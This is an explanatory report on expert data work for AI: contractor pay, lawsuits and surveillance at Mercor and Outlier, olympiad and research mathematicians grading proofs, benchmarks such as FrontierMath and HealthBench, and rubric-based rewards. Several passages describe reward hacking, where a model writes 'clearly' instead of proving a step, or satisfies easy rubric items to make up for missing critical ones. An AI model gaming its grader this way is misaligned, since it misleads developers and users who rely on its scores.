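The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $133 each. That is about three hours of work at the video editor's $45 an hour, or half an hour at the dermatologist's $250. Most contractors therefore work part-time or earn far less per hour than the best advertisements offer, and probably both.

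Whether the pay is good depends on what else a person could earn. Kozak earns as much in 20 hours a week for Mercor as in 40 hours at her school job. A surgeon might have no interest in a rate that doubles a social worker's pay.

### Contractors and sudden endings

Vendors hire most annotators as independent contractors. California law entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and repayment of business expenses, as the law firm King & Siegel explains in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Hiring contractors saves vendors money and suits the irregular demand for annotation. Contractor status matters little to a hospital doctor with a few free hours, but someone who relies on annotation for a living has no protection against a month without work.

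Projects can also come back on worse terms. Posada cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers on these platforms. Almost all said that demands grew, time per task shrank and pay fell. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person article about training AI, also describes a project that ended without notice, and reports Mercor's position that contractors choose when to work.

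Posada (2026) argues in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* that these conditions come from an older and much cheaper part of the industry. He interviewed 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and studied web traffic and annotation instructions. One of the workers, Rogelio, had taught computing until the economic crisis and the pandemic left his family without an income. His 13-year-old son found that they could label pictures of cars and streets on two platforms, Hive and Scale's Remotasks. Rogelio earned just over $2 on his first day. Marking objects in people's homes, a task called Beast Mode, once brought the family $20 in a day. The task disappeared in early 2021, and their earnings fell below the $5 a week Hive required for a payout.

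In March 2024 Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Scale said it had given workers three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyan workers never received it because of what it called operational errors.

The clause that lets Outlier close a physician's account without notice appeared word for word in Remotasks' terms in 2021. This is strong evidence for Posada's view that gig-style terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers, as summarized by Hendrix (2026) in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*. But losing an account would harm a physician, who still has a profession, much less than Rogelio's family, who had almost nothing else.

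Unpaid time also reduces hourly earnings. Suppose a project pays $50 an hour but first requires six unpaid hours of reading instructions and taking tests. If it then provides 20 paid hours, the annotator earns $1,000 for 26 hours, or about $38 an hour. If it ends after five paid hours, the annotator earns about $23 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, reports that overtime brought lower pay.

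### The lawsuits against Scale AI and Mercor

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contributor, filed a class action in San Francisco Superior Court against Scale AI, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives, including Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. He claimed that Scale had misclassified its contributors as contractors. The defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the contributors were independent contractors.

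The court gave the settlement preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026. Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by 17 November, so King & Siegel's title was premature in saying that Scale "pays". Lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million, which would leave workers about $8.3 million before other costs. The settlement would not decide whether the workers were employees.

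The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale but dropped the investigation in May 2025. Another worker sued the company the same day, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

Mercor faces a similar claim in a federal court in Texas. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that the plaintiff in White v. Mercor, filed on 8 May 2026, accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. They include lawyers, doctors and engineers. The complaint alleges that Mercor sets their rates, controls their hours, watches their screens through a program called Insightful, and deducted hours before paying them. Control matters because a contractor is supposed to run a business of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are customers of Mercor but not parties to the case. (A separate suit,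 White and Beltran v. Mercor, is about the data breach of March 2026, as ComplianceHub.Wiki explains.)

In June Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private proceeding that replaces a trial, and Mercor wants each worker to go through it individually. Few people would hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars of unpaid time, so a company that can require individual arbitration may never face most of the claims. The judge issued an order on Mercor's motions on 12 November, but its text was still unpublished on 16 November. Outlier's terms also require American users to arbitrate and to give up class actions, according to the privacy company DeleteMe.

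### What vendors monitor

Vendors that pay by the hour have a reason to check that people work the hours they bill. Mercor says its time-tracking software does this and helps stop contractors from using AI to write their critiques.

On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria about Outlier's monitoring of workers. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of an entire work session. The complaints also object to repeated face scans. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none got an answer.

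Much of this recording relies on FullStory, a commercial program that logs what visitors do on a website. Simone Robutti of Reversing.Works told La Nación that Outlier cannot use it to follow people to other sites. FullStory itself could in theory link a person's activity across all the sites that use it, but his team has no way to show that it does. Other trackers reportedly sent data to Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn. volny.centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* points out that sending the data doesn't prove anyone used it for advertising.

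Some Outlier projects also use screen recording. Under terms Outlier published in August 2026, the software takes about one screenshot a minute and sometimes records video. Outlier warns that it may capture private messages. The software runs only during work sessions with screen sharing turned on, so most contributors may never encounter it.

Scale rejects the complaints. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also says that workers consent to its practices and switch on the screen recorder themselves, and that it does not sell their data. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November. A central question for regulators is whether workers consent freely, because a contributor who gets nearly all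 her income from Outlier can hardly refuse the conditions of an available project.

Monitoring also measures activity better than quality. A doctor who stops typing for ten minutes to think about a difficult case may look less busy than someone who clicks through twenty answers without reading them.

### Why experts do this work, and who stays

Contributors told Scale in surveys and interviews that the main attractions were flexible income, interesting work and the chance to improve AI. The company published these results to promote Outlier and chose happy contributors as examples. One is Toni, a software engineer in Germany with a doctorate in computer science, who uses Outlier to learn how language models work.

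Independent reporting supports parts of this account. Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, told CNN that patients will ask AI systems for medical advice anyway and that she wants the answers to be accurate and safe. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026), she describes writing questions for Mercor based on cases from her decades of practice, and stepping in when a reply could mislead or alarm a patient. Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco who works 50 to 60 hours a week, spends about ten more on Mercor on her days off.

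Other people come because they have lost work. Peter Valdes-Dapena had written about cars for more than 20 years when his employer laid him off in 2024, and he spent months applying for full-time jobs before he turned to Mercor. Katie Williams, who trained as a video editor, jokes that she is training AI to take her job someday by writing captions for clips and rating AI-made videos.

Many workers value flexibility, but it has limits. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," Thomas Le Bonniec, the DiPLab study's lead author, told Reuters. Workers who need the money for rent have to take projects when they appear, while a doctor with a salary can ignore inconvenient ones.

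When pay falls or a project is badly run, the annotators with the best alternatives will probably leave first, and they are often the practising professionals whom customers want most. Those who remain don't necessarily do worse work. People who grade answers every day get a lot of practice and have a strong reason to keep their accounts in good standing. They might well apply a rubric more reliably than a surgeon who logs in twice a month, though they would be less likely to know about a recent change in treatment guidelines.

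Some incentives favour speed. Workers told Le Bonniec that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows just over seven minutes per task for someone who works all 24 hours, and less than five for someone who takes eight hours off. The bonus adds $0.50 to $1 per task, but only if the worker reaches the target, so anyone who stops to check a source risks losing all of it. It is unclear whether Outlier offered such bonuses on medical or legal projects, where a single task may take hours.

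Insecure work may also affect what annotators are willing to report. A cardiologist who thinks a rubric is wrong can say so, leave the project and go back to the hospital, but a contributor who depends on the platform, and knows it can close her account without giving a reason, may enter the score she expects the reviewer to want.

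## Mathematics: olympiad medalists and research mathematicians

Each year, secondary-school students from more than 100 countries compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where they have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. They write proofs, and graders score each one from 0 to 7. A medal is direct evidence that someone can find hard proofs, and AI developers have recruited medalists to write problems for models and grade the models' solutions.

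Mercor's *IMO Experts*, a job listing for a project at an unnamed AI laboratory, offers $54 to $93 an hour. The job is open to medalists, other contestants, and people who write or select contest problems. Those hired write original olympiad problems with complete solutions and check models' solutions for false steps and missing arguments. The stated aim is a model that solves such problems better than the best human contestants.

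The hourly range is only a guide, because Mercor pays for each problem or review that it accepts. If it paid $200 for a problem that took three hours to write, the writer would earn $67 an hour, or $44 if Mercor rejected one problem in three. Even the top of the range is far below the $250 an hour that Mercor has advertised for dermatologists. Many medalists are still students, so they probably have fewer well-paid alternatives than doctors do.

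For mathematicians in general, most of Mercor's contracts have paid $40 to $75 an hour, according to its job listing *Mathematics Expert*, which replaced an earlier one for problem writers. Mercor asks for a graduate degree in mathematics or an equivalent record in research or competitions. The work includes writing problems with reference answers and grading models' proofs. Graders have to check that each step follows, that the proof covers unusual cases, and that any theorem it relies on applies. Mercor wants people who can "tell a proof from a convincing sketch". Applicants join a waiting list and may wait several months for an invitation to a paid project.

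Smaller vendors recruit from the same group. Hillclimb (2025) advertises problems written by mathematicians ranging from IMO medalists to research professors and promises AI labs new data within days.

### Why a proof needs a judge

One of Google DeepMind's test problems shows the difference between checking an answer and checking a proof. It belongs to IMO-Bench, a set of tests that Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The sides a, b and c of a triangle satisfy

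a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b)

and the task is to find the largest possible value of a + b + c. The answer is 8. A program can check that in an instant, but a model could also get 8 by trying thousands of triangles and noticing that none of them goes higher.

A proof has to rule out every perimeter above 8. Call the three brackets x, y and z, which are positive in any triangle and add up to a + b + c. Since x + y = 2b and x + z = 2a, the equation becomes (x + y)²(x + z)² = 32xyz. Now (x + y)(x + z) equals x(x + y + z) + yz, and a sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Squaring shows that the left side of the equation is at least 4xyz(x + y + z), so x + y + z can't exceed 8. The proof also needs a triangle that reaches 8, such as the right-angled triangle with two equal sides and a perimeter of 8.

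A solution that left out this triangle, or justified the inequality with a false rule, would still reach the answer 8, so an automatic check of the answer would give it full marks. Somebody has to read the argument to find the flaw, and many olympiad proofs run to several pages.

Many olympiad problems have no final answer to check. One geometry problem in IMO-Bench originally asked for a proof that a certain angle is 45 degrees. DeepMind's version asks for a third of the angle, so that a program can check for the answer 15. But a solver can find that number from an accurate drawing, without a proof.

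### How DeepMind used medalists

A panel of mathematicians and IMO medalists, with ten gold and five silver medals between them, vetted the problems in IMO-Bench. The collection contains 400 short-answer problems, 60 problems that require proofs, and 1,000 model-written solutions graded by human experts.

The short-answer problems come from past contests, with 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Models may have seen the originals in training, so experts and language models reworded them, changed numbers or added irrelevant details. Every model DeepMind tested did worse on the altered versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the answers, because the same answer can take several forms. It agreed with human graders on 791 of the 800 solutions checked.

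There are 30 basic and 30 advanced proof problems. Of the advanced problems, medalists wrote 18 from scratch, six are altered from the 2024 IMO, and six come unchanged from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Under the grading guide, a complete proof earns 7 points, one with minor errors earns 6, a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant result earns 1, and a worthless attempt earns 0. Human graders may also give scores in between.

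| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

GPT-5 got about two-thirds of the short answers right but earned only a fifth of the points on advanced proofs. Part of the gap arises because the proof test uses different, harder problems. Deep Think's lead also calls for caution, because DeepMind wrote the tests and used them while developing that model.

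A more powerful version of Grok 4 earned 76.2% of the points on the American olympiad problems, which were available online, but only 11.1% on the medalists' unpublished ones. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 52.4% to 15.1%. The new problems may simply have been harder, and six contest problems are a small sample. But Deep Think dropped only from 69.0% to 61.1%, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the other models' larger drops. A laboratory that tested its model only on published contests could badly overestimate the model's ability.

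DeepMind also built an automatic proof grader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the proof, a reference solution and the grading guide. Across 14 public models, the grader's average scores correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87.

These figures compare averages over 30 problems, so many errors cancel out. Grading individual proofs is much harder. Given only the problem and a proposed solution, o3, the best model on the 1,000 graded solutions, put 54.0% of them in the correct category out of four, compared with about 25% for guessing. Even with a reference solution, the automatic grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or penalized correct but unusual proofs. Such a grader can help rank models, but it isn't reliable enough to decide whether a particular proof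 is correct.

Luong and colleagues write that the short-answer and proof tests played a "crucial role" in developing the version of Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Experts graded many internal versions on the advanced problems, and this let the team see which changes helped. Grading 170 systems on 30 problems each produces about 5,100 grades. These grades could shape the final model even if no training procedure used them, because they helped the team decide which versions to develop further.

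### The medalists who graded OpenAI's proofs

OpenAI also announced a gold-level result at the 2025 IMO. Its experimental model worked under the contestants' time limits, without the internet or other tools, and wrote proofs for five of the six problems. Three former medalists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. OpenAI arranged this grading itself, whereas the olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's solutions.

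These grades came after the model had written its answers, so they measured its ability but did not contribute to it. There is no public evidence that the three medalists helped train the model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two of the model's developers disclosed little about training beyond the general principle of rewarding good behaviour. One of them, Sheryl Hsu, said that the ability to grade outputs without a single right answer had contributed a lot. She also recalled that her colleague Alex Wei, a former mathematics competitor, had graded the results of an internal test himself. As at DeepMind, someone with contest experience was helping to judge progress before the competition.

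### Too many proofs for human graders

A month before the 2025 IMO, the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that an AI could solve its problems in real time. Training a model on proofs would require someone to judge them, and Tao said on a podcast, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on batches of 64 problems, with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 proofs per batch. If medalists graded these proofs at 15 minutes each, one batch would take 256 hours and cost $14,000 to $24,000 at Mercor's rates. DeepMind's 5,100 grades would cover about five batches. A run of 300 batches would take about 77,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $4–7 million. A large laboratory could pay that, but it would have much more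 trouble finding enough graders, and its computers would sit idle while they read.

Tao's prediction about the olympiad proved wrong within weeks, but he may well have been right about the shortage of graders. Developers got around it by having models do the grading.

For QED-Nano, the researchers collected about 5,000 problems from contests and an online forum, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each. One rubric gives 1 point for a certain inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence stays within bounds and 2 for showing that it repeats. It also lists claims that earn no points and errors that cap the score. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores every proof by the rubric, and reinforcement learning trains QED-Nano to earn higher scores.

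The resulting model has only 4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeekMath-V2, whose proofs it first learned to imitate. It scored 40% on DeepMind's proof problems, or 57% when allowed up to two million tokens per problem. No medalist had to grade its proofs during training, but experts had already done much of the work, mostly without being paid by an AI laboratory. Qu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 had used human judgements at several stages, and contest authors and forum members had supplied the original problems and solutions.

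*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that the Chinese company MiniMax trained itself. Separate parts of the training taught MiniMax's M3 model to write proofs, find errors in them, and repair them after criticism. According to MiniMax's *MaxProof* post, the model learned to find errors from a collection of trusted analyses of proofs. At test time, it writes many proofs, criticizes and revises them, and picks one by tournament. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USA olympiad.

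MiniMax designed its grader above all to avoid accepting wrong proofs. As with reward models, if the grader accepts "clearly" in place of a difficult step, the model in training learns to write "clearly" instead of proving the step. Rejecting a correct proof also does harm, but usually less, because the model can try again.

Stricter grading accepts fewer incorrect proofs but rejects more correct ones. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system for the 2026 IMO, in which two models judged each proof eight times apiece and the system accepted it only if all 16 verdicts were favourable. In a test on 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted only about 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 favourable verdicts cut the share of correct proofs rejected to 59% but raised the share of incorrect proofs accepted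 to 17%. One proof that received 16 favourable verdicts depended on a false claim about symmetry, and a simple counterexample refuted its result.

In this test, three other models decided which proofs were correct, so a mistake they all shared would go unnoticed. The competition revealed such mistakes. Nvidia's own graders and the three outside models both put the system's total at about 32 points, but the official human graders gave it 30, one point above the gold cut-off. The disagreement came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where the models had credited proofs that the official graders gave only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". Another model on the panel might not have caught the error, which human graders found in a few hours.

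Nvidia still needed people to write its test problems. It worked on 200 new ones with Titu Andreescu, who has written olympiad problems for decades. He and four others also helped grade proofs. For training, Nvidia had another model generate and judge solutions to almost 16,000 existing problems.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

As models improved at olympiad problems, test makers turned to research mathematicians. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of difficult, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another exact mathematical object, so a program can score it. The hardest level, Tier 4, came later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, professional mathematicians wrote its 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve.

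OpenAI had commissioned the original collection. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI paid for 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to name the company publicly, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. By then many mathematicians had contributed without knowing who the sponsor was. Epoch admits that it could have told them an AI company was paying, and should have been more open.

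The mathematicians had reason to object, since someone who would gladly write a problem for a public measure of AI progress might not want to write one that a single laboratory owns. The arrangement also made OpenAI's scores harder to trust. OpenAI ran the o3 tests itself, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch was not involved.

Later results allow a rough check on whether OpenAI's access helped its models. If a model had memorized solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of these problems and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 7 of the 28 problems open to OpenAI and 11 of the 20 that Epoch had kept secret. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is some evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro had not memorized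 solutions, but it doesn't show that o3 hadn't. It also can't rule out a subtler advantage, since a laboratory that knows a test's topics can choose its training problems to match.

Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in late 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98% in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the tier to 43 problems in June. Still, once a model solves nearly every problem, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better.

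### Problems that nobody has solved

Test writers can make a test harder by using questions whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's collection of open problems includes finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and -1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had failed to find one for decades, but a program can check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

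Epoch's main cost for this collection is paying mathematicians, who have to find important problems whose solutions a program can check, then write the program. Epoch has removed two problems because their checking programs weren't reliable enough, and others because a solution wouldn't have been interesting enough. So far only OpenAI has bought access to the programs, but this time Epoch owns the problems.

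A second test, from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, requires full proofs and uses 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the test needs no human graders. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 that remained unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

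### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and then chose these manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent group of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the results.

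OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead credited outside experts with finding the error. It also reported that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the rest.

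A Lean proof almost removes the risk of a false step. But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post about an earlier OpenAI release, explains that it does not guarantee the theorem is the one people wanted. If someone translating the triangle problem into Lean typed 3 instead of 2 in the equation, the computer would accept a proof that the perimeter is at most 12, which is true for the mistyped equation but useless for the original problem. A mathematician therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question.

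A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new. All ten results in that earlier release had Lean proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Only people who knew that literature could have noticed the missing credit.

A correct proof isn't necessarily readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have binned it. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the manuscripts he saw cited other authors better than before.

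### What medalists and specialists can still add

A medalist can still write new problems in a familiar style and catch errors that model graders share. Both tasks need far fewer people than grading every proof in a training run. Nvidia commissioned 200 new problems, and DeepMind's public collection for testing graders has 1,000 solutions. A laboratory will learn less from new olympiad problems once its model solves nearly all of them, although they remain useful for testing smaller models.

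Contest skill helps less with OpenAI's manuscripts. Olympiad problems use school mathematics, and the people who set them know a solution. Judging a claimed advance in operator algebras takes years of study in that field, which perhaps only a few dozen people have done. Many medalists become research mathematicians, but their research, rather than their medals, then qualifies them for this work, and only in their own areas. OpenAI had the same difficulty on a smaller scale in February 2026, when its model attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After specialists commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right, but it had to give up one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

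Formal checking can reduce this work because specialists don't have to search for false steps and can focus on whether the statement is right, new and worth knowing. For the results without Lean proofs, they have to do both. Some may refuse to do it. The Association for Human Mathematics has called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and it objects to a publisher releasing hundreds of machine-written texts and leaving others to check them.

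## Professional work: how experts write tasks and grading criteria

A legal memo has no answer key and can't be formally checked in Lean. Developers turn professional judgement into a training score by having experts write a rubric for each task, much like those used to score QED-Nano's proofs, and then having a model apply it.

### From a task to a score

Suppose an employment lawyer writes a task in which a manager at a small company asks a chatbot what to do about a former employee who is threatening to sue for unpaid overtime. The lawyer lists what a good answer should contain and avoid, and gives each item a weight.

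| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Tells the manager to keep all timesheets, pay records and messages about the employee's hours | +5 |
| Advises her to speak to a lawyer before replying | +3 |
| Uses language that someone without legal training can follow | +2 |
| States how long the former employee has to sue without asking which state's law applies | −4 |

A second lawyer then reviews the list. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) requires each criterion to be an objective, specific and self-contained statement that a grader can mark as pass or fail, like a software test. The third item is the weakest by that standard, because two graders may disagree about what counts as plain language.

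Once the reviewer approves the rubric, a model called the judge reads each answer and decides which of the four statements are true of it. Suppose one answer tells the manager in plain English to keep all her records, then adds that the former employee has two years to sue. It doesn't mention a lawyer. Its score is

(5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 3/10 = 0.3

The denominator leaves out the penalty because a perfect answer earns 10 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as the standard formula, which sets any negative total to 0. Some researchers instead give an answer 4 points for avoiding the penalty and divide by 14, which would raise this score to 7/14, or 0.5. The choice makes little difference to training, because the usual procedure only compares answers to the same prompt, and both formulas rank those answers in the same order except where the first sets negative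 totals to 0.

Another answer tells the manager to keep everything, recommends a lawyer, is easy to read and gives no time limit. It also suggests calling the former employee's new boss to warn him about her. That could be illegal retaliation, but no criterion mentions it, so the answer scores 10 out of 10. The lawyer writing the criteria could add a penalty for it, but she can't anticipate every piece of bad advice.

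Adding up points creates a different problem. An answer that leaves out the records but recommends a lawyer, in plain language and without a time limit, scores 0.5, while the answer that got the most important point right scores 0.3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that a model in training can learn to make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones.

Some professional rubrics are much closer to an answer key. Bencheck and colleagues publish one for a banking task in which the private equity firm TPG is considering buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The model is given a spreadsheet and has to raise the annual growth rate of payroll costs from 5% to 7%, then calculate investors' returns for two possible sale dates. All ten criteria are numbers. The first is an annual return of 29.79%, and anything from 29.49% to 30.09% passes. A list of the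 ten correct numbers would get full marks, and a model that left out the payroll change would probably get most of them wrong.

Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes math rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps even when the final answer is right.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) evaluates how models handle 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes how HealthBench was made. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A language model produced most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from health questions that people often search for. For 3,671 of the conversations,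 OpenAI can also use 34 shared criteria, which several physicians validated and which cover critical behaviour such as sending someone to emergency care.

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible, as in the overtime example. GPT-4.1 grades the answers. The Decoder reports that it agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, which is a high standard only if physicians often agree.

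OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers. Physicians who could start from the answers of September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians who wrote without a model's answers to start from. These scores don't show that the models give better medical advice in general, because about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards an answer for including something, and a physician who writes three good sentences may miss items that a long answer happens to cover.

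A later test, HealthBench Professional, gave physicians a fairer chance. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected answers from physicians in the matching specialty, who had unlimited time and web access. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to make models fail. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, still outscored the physicians and every other model. OpenAI built both the test and the winning product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

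### GDPval and the case for comparing whole answers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's other large evaluation of professional work, doesn't depend on rubrics. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by the expert who wrote the task. The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. A typical task takes a professional seven hours, and at least three people reviewed each one.

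For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared models' work with the human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as equal to or better than the expert's. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier, the figure was 13.7%, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*.

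A grader who compares two whole documents can react to anything in them, including a flaw that nobody predicted. But each comparison took over an hour of expert time, and the published results use nine comparisons per task for each model. Testing one model once therefore takes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours. A rubric requires expert time only when people write and review it, and a judge model can then apply it as often as training requires.

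OpenAI tried to get around this by training a model to compare the documents. The model's judgments matched experts' 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

GDPval also leaves out a difficult part of most jobs, which is working out what the task is. Its prompts give the full context, but a consultant may spend the first day finding out what the client really wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, they performed worse.

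The best score had risen by December 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 and reported that expert judges had rated the model's work as equal to or better than the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks, described in its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with an Elo rating of 1890. These ratings come from comparisons between models, so, like a reward model's scores, they are meaningful only relative to each other and don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

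### Training on rubrics

HealthBench and GDPval measure models, but a rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this method at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They used about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 items. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7, optional items 0.3, and items for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

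The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass through the medical prompts produces about 320,000 answers. GPT-4o-mini judged them either by checking each rubric item separately or by giving a single mark from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric. The single mark worked better overall, although it doesn't show which items an answer missed.

Language models, not experts, wrote most of these rubrics, using reference answers as a stand-in for expert knowledge. To find out what human authors would add, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts for which physicians had written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others.

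| What the training score relied on | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| No score: the model imitated expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

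The small gap between the last two rows suggests that physicians may not have to write rubrics themselves, though it doesn't show that models write better ones. If a physician supplies or approves one good answer, a model can turn it into criteria that work about as well for training. Without that answer, training on the model's rubrics led to scores roughly four points lower.

### How models learn to exploit rubrics

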